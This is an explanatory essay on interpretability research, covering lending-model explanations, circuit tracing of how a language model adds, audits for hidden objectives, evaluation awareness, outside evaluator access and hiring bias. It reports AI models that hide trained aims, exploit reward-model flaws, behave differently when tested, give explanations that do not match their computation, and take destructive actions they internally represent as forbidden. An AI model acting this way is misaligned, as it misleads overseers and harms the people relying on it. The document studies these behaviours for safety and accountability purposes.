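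An auditor with access to the real decisions could quickly detect the loan model's discrimination by comparing approval rates for men and women. Subtler discrimination would be harder to spot, and an auditor who relied on LIME or SHAP alone might clear the lender. The experiment involved deliberate deceit, so it is not evidence that an honest lender's explanations are usually wrong. But an honest lender's explanations also depend on how the model treats unrealistic applicants, and the lender would have no particular reason to notice if this made them misleading.

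### Whether opacity is a legal obstacle

Amodei's claim overstates the law. Regulation B and the GDPR require a truthful account of the decision, but they don't forbid lenders to use a model that nobody understands. Regulation B's commentary allows more than one method of producing that account. Barocas and colleagues think principal reasons and counterfactuals are appealing partly because they seem to let a lender make its model as complicated as it likes and still comply.

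Mortgage applications also consist mostly of tabular data on income, debt and payment history. Rudin found that simple models predict as well as black boxes on this kind of data. A lender using an additive model like the one for pneumonia can read each factor's exact contribution and compare it with the average, without LIME, SHAP or tools for inspecting a model's internals.

The claim is stronger for language models, which were Amodei's main subject. A lender might give a language model an applicant's payslips, bank statements and covering letter, and ask it for a decision. The model has no fixed list of factors from which to identify a principal reason. It will readily generate reasons when prompted, probably similar to those on the government's sample form, but the lender cannot assume that they match what the model computed. Without another way to check, the lender cannot honestly certify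 that its notice gives the actual reasons. It could avoid the problem by using the model only to extract the figures and a readable formula to make the decision, though it would then have to check that the figures were right.

A circuit diagram would not help the applicant in any of these cases, and it would hardly count as the concise, intelligible explanation that the Court of Justice requires. But it might help someone check the explanation she does get. Suppose the notice gives her income as the reason for the refusal, but researchers find a pattern of activations that represents her district, and removing it changes the refusal to an approval. In that case, the notice omitted a factor that affected the decision.

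Changing the district on the application and running the model again is often an easier way to learn this. Looking inside the model becomes worthwhile when that test fails. A language model might infer the district from her bank branch, her employer and the shops on her statements, which would be hard to change all at once. Or the model might behave differently when someone is testing it, as in Slack's experiment. Anyone who could read the program in that experiment would have seen the detector and the second model immediately, but a neural network could learn to do the same without leaving such an obvious sign in its weights.

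The lender's own auditors could use this evidence, as could the regulators and courts that already receive disputed trade secrets in Europe. It would be easier to use against a lender than in its defence, because one experiment can show that a notice omitted a reason, while showing that a notice is complete requires ruling out every other important factor. Researchers cannot yet explain enough of a large language model to do that.

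## How a language model adds two numbers, and how it says it does

Addition is one of the easiest language model behaviors to explain, because researchers can test every sum in a range and always know the right answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, then asked the model how it had done the sum. The model's explanation did not match the computation they had traced.

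Their tracing was only partial. Two years earlier, other researchers had decoded a much smaller network almost completely, and it helps to start with that example.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 is 37. The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models. Transformers combine attention, which moves information between positions in a text, with blocks of neurons, which process it at each position. This one had a single layer with 512 neurons.

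The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems. It soon memorised those but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too.

By studying the weights and activations, the researchers found that the network places each number on a circle. It represents *a* by the cosine and sine of an angle:

cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113

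Counting up by one moves the position by one hour mark if *k* is 1, and by 14 marks if *k* is 14. The network uses five values of *k* at once (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the researchers call the key frequencies.

Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. The attention and the neurons do this with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

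sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

The right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores lower, though sometimes only slightly. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 marks come to 112, one mark short of a full circle. Adding the scores from all five frequencies widens the gap. If the frequencies count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the answer that is off by 8 totals 1.4.

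Patterns in the network's weights could exist without affecting its answers, so the researchers removed or replaced parts of the network and measured its loss, which is low when the network gives high probabilities to the right answers. Before these changes, the loss was 0.00000024.

| Change to the network | Effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the activations of 433 neurons with values calculated from sines and cosines | Rises 3% |
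| Delete everything from the outputs except the five frequencies | Falls 70% |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' output that carry the sines and cosines of the sum | Falls 50% |
| Delete those parts and keep the rest | Rises to 5.27, worse than random guessing |

Deleting any one of the five frequencies also seriously damaged the network's performance, while deleting any other frequency did no damage. The network improved when the researchers kept only what their explanation covered, which is especially good evidence for the explanation because the parts they left out were apparently hurting performance.

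The explanation also showed why the network had improved so suddenly. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the circuit started to form after about 1,400 passes and grew steadily for another 8,000, while the score on unseen problems hardly moved. That score jumped only when training began to remove the memorised answers.

The researchers needed a lot of manual work to explain one small network that does one task, and other networks may use different methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a network that does modular addition with images. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn the task without these trigonometric identities. Knowing that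 a network adds perfectly is therefore not enough to know how it adds.

### A readable stand-in for the model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, is far too large for this kind of reading, and many of its neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers often deal with this by training a second network to describe the model's activations in terms of features. The best-known kind, the sparse autoencoder, rebuilds the activations at one point in a model by adding up features, and is penalised in training for using many at once. The resulting features often correspond to concepts that people recognise. Researchers label a feature after looking at the texts that activate it, rather than choosing the concepts in advance.

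A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain but not how the model's neurons transform them. For that, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a relative called a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to imitate the blocks of neurons. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and all later ones. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

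Σ ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² + λ Σ tanh(*c* × ‖*d*‖ × *a*)

Here *y* is the real output of a block of neurons and *ŷ* is the imitation of that output, so the first sum penalises inaccuracy. The second sum runs over the features and penalises activity. In it, *a* is how active a feature is and ‖*d*‖ is the size of its output weights. The developer sets the constants λ and *c*.

For Haiku, the team trained 30 million features, with an average of 235 active for each word or word-piece. Replacing the neurons with these features produces what the team calls a replacement model. It is a rough copy, with an average reconstruction error of about 22%. For a smaller language model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next word-piece as the original in half of the test cases, excluding those where the original was very confident.

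To study one prompt, the team adds "error nodes", which contain whatever the features failed to reproduce, and copies the real model's attention patterns, which determine where in the text each position gets its information. The outputs then match the real model's exactly, but partly because of corrections that nobody can interpret.

Once the attention is fixed, each feature's input is a sum. Every earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by a weight, much as each late payment contributes −40 points to the credit score in the first section. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, leading from the words of the prompt through the features to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of contributions. Software removes the least important ones, but hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links often remain. The researchers group similar features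 by hand.

### Two routes to 95

To label the addition features, the team ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. The graph for 36 + 59 showed the model using several routes in parallel.

Some features estimate the size of the answer. Features for numbers of roughly the right size lead to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and from there to one for a sum near 92. Other features work out the last digit exactly. Those for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which makes answers ending in 5 more likely. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (There is also a route of medium precision between these two.)

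The feature for 6 + 9 works like one entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such features. A feature's input is an amount that depends on the first number plus an amount that depends on the second, and the feature becomes active when the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for these two sums add up to the same amount as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs have the same first numbers (1 and 2) and the same second numbers (3 and 4). At least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must then pass the threshold too, even though neither makes 5. The model therefore has to recognise particular combinations of numbers before it can recognise their sum.

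This account describes the replacement model, so the team tested it by changing features in the real Haiku, usually by reversing their values. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the last-digit route but left the estimate of 92 mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, which has the last digit it would get from adding 9 and 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The team warns against reading much into the exact numbers. Reversing the features for rough size suppressed the estimate but did not affect the last-digit route.

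A more convincing test used an academic citation. Haiku was predicting the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared, and the 6 + 9 feature was active, apparently because the model was adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature's label came from plain sums, but it correctly predicted the new last digit in a text that contained none.

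### The model's own explanation

Haiku wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same kinds of features as before, with no sign of the schoolbook method.

The estimate of 92 remained intact when the last-digit route was disrupted, which is stronger evidence against Haiku's explanation than the answer of 98. In the schoolbook method, the tens digit depends on the carry, so disrupting the ones should have disrupted the tens too. The answer of 98 would not refute the explanation by itself, since anyone who misread 36 as 39 and then carried the one would also get 98.

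Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which usually describe the schoolbook method, but it learned to add as training adjusted its weights until its answers were right. Lipton had described a similar problem with a game-playing system, though that system used one model to play and another to explain, whereas Haiku does both.

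The mechanistic explanation of how Haiku adds therefore disagrees with the one Haiku gives users, and each is better for some purposes. The schoolbook explanation is short and its arithmetic is correct, so it is more useful than an attribution graph for teaching a child to add or checking that the answer is 95. But a developer who believed it could easily misjudge what Haiku can do. Carrying the one works the same way for twenty-digit numbers, whereas combining an estimate with a last digit works only if the estimate is within about five of the answer, however large the numbers are.

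Haiku wrote its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before answering, can be part of the computation, but it can leave out a factor that affected the answer, such as an applicant's race. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses attribution graphs to trace selected steps of the written reasoning and look for mismatches with the model's internal computation.

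### How to tell if a circuit is right

Interventions show that a feature affects the answer, but not how much of the computation the researchers have found or whether the real model works the way the graph suggests. Ameisen and colleagues measure these separately.

Completeness is how much a graph relies on features instead of error nodes. In one example from the 18-layer model, features supplied about 80% of the input to the important parts of the graph. But errors accumulate along a path, and only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. The team did not calculate these figures for its simplified diagrams, including the one for addition. The diagrams leave out features that are dull but necessary, such as one for "this is a maths problem".

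To measure faithfulness, Lindsey and colleagues made the same changes in the replacement model and the real one and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers. Some of the agreement in the case studies is also automatic, because the interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which forces the direct effects on features before that layer to match the graph. The team therefore relied mostly on changes in the model's final answer, but even for these they usually tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect.

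This is much weaker evidence than Nanda and colleagues had. They replaced most of the neurons with their formulas, and the network still solved the problems.

Labels are another source of error. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled the 6 + 9 feature from ordinary text, they thought it stood for a sum ending in 5. They found the mistake by running all the sums, but nobody can run every request a model might refuse. They also expect features for refusals to be much harder to tell apart.

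The method also gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were all successes. Ameisen and colleagues describe some of the failures. In one case, Haiku was asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The model had picked out the right year through its attention, which the method copies without explaining, so the graph showed little more than that B was the label of the correct option. In another case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware. Almost everything in the relevant part of the graph was an error node, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

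### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one explanation may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network with two layers of three neurons that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average of 536 valid interpretations as a series of logical steps. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" always give the same answer through different steps.

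None of the networks in the wider experiments had just one such explanation. The number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the network but fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once. Language models are large but also learn a huge number of tasks, so it is hard to say how many explanations to expect for them.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for the same problem in three real language models with one to two billion parameters. The work started from a demonstration by Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, in which removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions and chose 12 neurons for each. Copying in those neurons' activations from the question's first step, such as "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?",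 made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Copying in the activations of random neurons never did this.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 combinations of each set of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer on their own. This was more common when the model's confidence in its original answer had been lower. A researcher who found only one of these groups could correctly report that it changes the answer, but would be wrong to call it the only circuit that does.

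In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, so by the usual standard the 12 neurons were part of the circuit for capitals. But when Yavuz gave them the activations they had on questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed. They apparently supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and showed no sign of carrying information about the particular country. Deleting a part can break a computation without revealing what the part contributes. The citation test is therefore better evidence than the reversals, since the swap produced a specific wrong year that the researchers could predict.

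*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that evidence from circuits changes when researchers make different but equally defensible analytic choices. It also cites earlier work by Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores can depend heavily on seemingly minor details of how researchers remove the parts of the model outside the circuit.

Here, a single model has many good explanations, whereas Marx and colleagues found many good models for one set of criminal records. Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter if people only want to predict or control the model, since any explanation that lets them do so is enough. It matters more if the explanation is supposed to settle a dispute, because two auditors could examine the same refusal, follow accepted methods, and give a court different accounts of what caused it.

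### Work since the Haiku study

Some researchers now doubt that they need learned features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire argue that a model's own neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output, not only at what activates them. One neuron adds the name "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If these results hold up, researchers could trace the model itself and avoid the errors of a stand-in, although they would still have to show which of several groups of neurons mattered.

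Others have studied attention, the biggest gap in the Haiku graphs. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examining attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention. They found that the mechanism for choosing multiple-choice answers also operates in many other kinds of text. More generally, a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its overall behaviour, so a label based on one kind of prompt may be badly incomplete.

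Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results from an improved version that picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Such a tool might show that a model represents "Texas" while working out the capital of the state containing Dallas, but it would not show how the model gets from Texas to Austin.

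The methods also still need a lot of human judgement. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to models that process images, but human experts have to derive the final circuit from each graph. Researchers also remain far from describing how a large model handles every input, as Nanda and colleagues did for theirs. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) are still working on one of the obstacles in a single-layer transformer. When a model packs many features into limited space, its weights appear to connect unrelated features, and researchers have to work out which connections are real.

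Models' written explanations are becoming less useful as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Haiku could add two small numbers this way, and its successors can solve harder problems, including some whose answers people cannot check.

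## Searching a model for hidden aims before release

Haiku's wrong explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did no harm, because anyone can check that the answer is 95. Alignment researchers worry more about a model that misreports its aims. An "aim" here is a tendency to work towards some result in many situations, including ones that never came up in training, and it need not involve feelings or a conscious plan.

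Developers can ask a model whether it has an aim they didn't intend, but a model without one and a model concealing one would both answer no. Behavioural tests have the same weakness if the model can recognise them. AI safety researchers most want interpretability to provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model says or how it behaves during tests.

### The auditing game

An audit is hard to evaluate when the model's real aims are unknown. Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, therefore planted an aim in a language model and asked four teams to find it. They published the results in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

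The aim was to get high scores from reward models, programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Reward models have flaws, and a language model can learn to exploit them for higher scores instead of giving better answers. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, including a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws and not to reveal its aim when asked.

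The finished model also exploited flaws that it had only read about and that the second stage of training had never rewarded. This is the best evidence that it had acquired a general aim, since separate habits would probably not have extended to those flaws.

Three teams could inspect the model's internals and search its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it did not find the aim. The successful teams used a mixture of sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to reveal the aim.

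It is hard to tell how much the internal tools contributed, because every team with access to the internals also had the training data. A sparse autoencoder can identify a feature that is active during odd answers, and the training texts that activate the same feature may then explain the feature. However, the invented documents in the training data described the flaws in plain English, so an ordinary text search could also find them. A fifth team with the data but no access to the internals would have been a useful comparison.

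The researchers also tried eight techniques, already knowing the model's hidden aim. One needed no access to the model's internals. They had trained the model to hide this aim when writing as the assistant, but it revealed the aim when they had it write the user's side of the conversation. The fourth team might therefore have succeeded with better prompts. An aim that arose by accident could be harder to find, because there might be no documents describing it.

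### Internal evidence in release decisions

Anthropic now uses interpretability in its safety assessments of new models, which it publishes in documents called system cards. For Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before staff could use the model in tools that let it act on its own. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the model's system card, researchers found no coherent misaligned goal. But they regularly found internal representations of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was doing something it shouldn't, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them.

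Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". "Aware" may be too strong a word for a pattern of activations, and finding the pattern does not show that it affected the model's actions. The finding could still help a developer decide what to fix. Better information might stop a model that deletes files because it has misjudged the consequences, but if the model represents the deletion as forbidden and goes ahead anyway, the developer probably has to change the training.

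The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November, turns this kind of evidence into a score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for a particular internal state. A score of 1 means the state is absent. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the state is unconnected to anything the model does, and scores of 6 or more mean the evidence connects the state to a specific choice.

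One of these states is evaluation awareness, in which the model internally treats the situation as a test and this affects a substantive choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A reader with only the transcripts would miss every case in which the model did not write that it suspected a test.

cheema objects that the card says almost nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Suppose that the model misbehaves in 1% of all transcripts, and never in the 43% where it suspects a test. If it would have behaved well in those anyway, the awareness makes no difference. But if it would otherwise have misbehaved in a tenth of them, the true rate is 1% + 4.3% = 5.3%. The 43% figure fits both cases.

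Researchers can estimate how test awareness affects a model's behaviour by suppressing the activations that represent it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represented being in a test, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. The model then misbehaved more often. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, described this work as an influential example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Suppressing these activations may change more than test awareness, but unlike a judge's score, this method measures behaviour.

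This evidence is only part of Anthropic's case that its models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, undetected misalignment that broadly affects a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It gives four reasons: the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion only if they are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which could undermine both the current assessment and the company's reassuring experience with earlier models.

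Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes this to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. The models' behavior, rather than a reading of their activations, prompted the change.

### Can interpretability reliably detect deception?

In the essay where he discussed mortgages, Amodei compared the long-term goal to an MRI scan for AI, a check-up that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He wanted interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. He found the auditing game encouraging because some of the successful teams had made good use of interpretability tools.

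Nanda disagreed the following month in the essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Current tools explain only part of a model's activations, so finding no deception in that part is weak evidence about the rest. Showing that a model has no deceptive mechanism is also much harder than finding one, and methods that work on today's models may fail on far more capable ones. Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests are reliable either, and recommends combining several imperfect methods, including interpretability.

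How much this matters depends on how sure a developer needs to be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden aim, and that an audit finds such aims with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has one anyway is

0.1 × (1 − *d*) / [0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9].

If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden aim, passing an audit that catches three-quarters of such aims would reduce that chance to 2.7%. To reduce it to 0.1%, the audit would have to catch more than 99% of them. Passing two separate audits that each catch three-quarters would reduce it to about 0.7%, but only if they tend to miss different aims. A model that recognises tests might pass several behavioural audits despite having a hidden aim, which is a good reason to include even a mediocre method that examines activations.

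Researchers can measure *d* only for aims they planted, so nobody knows it for aims that arise by accident. Even for planted aims, four teams examining one model are far too few to estimate it. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind turned away from ambitious reverse engineering, which fits Nanda's view. Nanda, Smith and their colleagues now choose safety problems where they think they can contribute more than others, and they measure progress on proxy tasks. These tasks stand in for a problem that researchers can't yet test directly, much as finding a planted aim stands in for finding a real one.

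Anthropic's statement of priorities a year later gives a different reason for urgency. Lindsey argues that as models write out less of their reasoning, developers may catch fewer problems by reading it. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore wants to improve and deploy tools that monitor activations directly. It also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment and to investigate the causes of bad behaviour after it occurs.

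Investigating a known incident is easier than the check-up that Amodei described. After an incident, researchers know what the model did and roughly where to look, and they can test a suspected cause by changing it. Before a release, they have to look for a problem that may not exist, in situations nobody has thought of. Lindsey's argument gives developers a reason to want better internal tools, but it doesn't show that those tools will be reliable. If written reasoning becomes less informative and the tools don't improve enough, developers will have less evidence.

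### Judging the work by what people do with it

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a standard that people can apply without settling this dispute. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, for some purpose beyond interpretability itself. They judge the work by how precisely the researchers describe the action and how well they have tested whether it helps. Saying "this could inform safety research" scores low on both, while work scores high if it edits a model's weights to correct a particular error and shows that the correction works without damaging anything else.

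The paper also asks researchers to compare their methods with simpler ones. This would be a hard test for much of the field. The paper cites a benchmark in which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

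They count Anthropic's analysis of activations during a 2025 safety audit of Claude as a success. The auditing game also did well on the first measure, because the teams had to name a specific aim that a developer could then try to remove. It did less well on the comparison with simpler methods, because no team had the training data without also having access to the model's internals.

Orgad and colleagues want to keep exploratory research, and they think that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because alignment concerns what a model is optimising for. That is compatible with Nanda's position, since internal evidence could be necessary for confidence in a model but not enough.

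### Who sees the result

An audit that finds a hidden aim leads to action only if the result reaches someone who can act on it. That is usually the developer, who can retrain the model, restrict it or delay its release. Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, so outsiders can apply them only to models whose weights are public. Orgad and colleagues point out that safety worries centre on powerful models whose developers often keep the weights private.

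The company chooses what to test and what to publish, and decides whether its own product is safe to release. The people the model will affect can read the system card but can't check its claims. For a fairness and accountability researcher, this is a serious weakness even in a technically excellent audit.

Developers have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. It therefore wants outside evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. In October it gave "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members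 and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. However, the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The first major result shows how much that exception can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not whether a model had hidden aims. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the removal, as it had the right to do. It also warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

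According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report still raised concern about how close companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI on its own, and some people in the field are calling for new regulation.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ considerably (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*; Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

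| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish some findings |
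| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Goodfire is the assessor whose announced task centres on interpretability, and the main readers of its work are OpenAI staff. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement may well make the models safer, but it does little to change who sees the internal evidence.

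The other three could tell the public more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why they need to be inside the company. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, but a misaligned model could do serious damage earlier, while the company is using it internally. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, looking at training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

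Critics told NPR that all this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage someone who wants to report a problem. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

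Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine a handful of models, and it may read their raw chains of thought. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disputes about access and redactions.

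In the Dun & Bradstreet case, a court or regulator had to decide how much of a trade secret the customer could see. At OpenAI, a committee of the parent foundation's board has that role. The committee may perform it well, but a fairness and accountability researcher would hardly call it an outside authority. Transluce's published terms also give the organization no power to delay a release.

None of the four assessments focuses on how a model treats different groups of people. A model with no hidden aim could pass every search for deception and still favour some job applicants because of their race or gender.

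## Correcting racial and gender bias in hiring decisions by language models

Three months after publishing the auditing game, Samuel Marks applied tools from alignment research to a fairness problem. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) studied language models that choose which job applicants to interview. Telling the models not to discriminate often failed, but editing their activations removed most of the bias.

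### The same résumé under different names

Karvonen and Marks borrowed their method from economists, who have long sent employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. They took just over 100 real résumés from IT workers, varied the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked a model whether to interview each candidate. The qualifications were identical, so any consistent difference in interview rates had to come from the name and pronouns.

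Earlier studies found that a simple instruction could prevent such bias, and Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions. One was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another was a warning of legal consequences that also prohibited favouring or disfavouring disadvantaged groups. The other two were a request to check for hidden assumptions and a long explanation of what fair hiring requires.

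All four instructions worked fairly well when the prompt contained little else. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table gives the results for four open models, whose weights anyone can download, when the prompt included details about Meta. Each gap is the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions.

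| Model | Simple prompt | With company details | With company details, after editing activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

Whenever realistic details produced a clear bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Some gaps were larger than the averages. Even with the longest instruction, which included a specific warning that a hiring system might, with good intentions, favour one group, Mistral selected 52.8% of Black candidates and 39.8% of white candidates for interviews.

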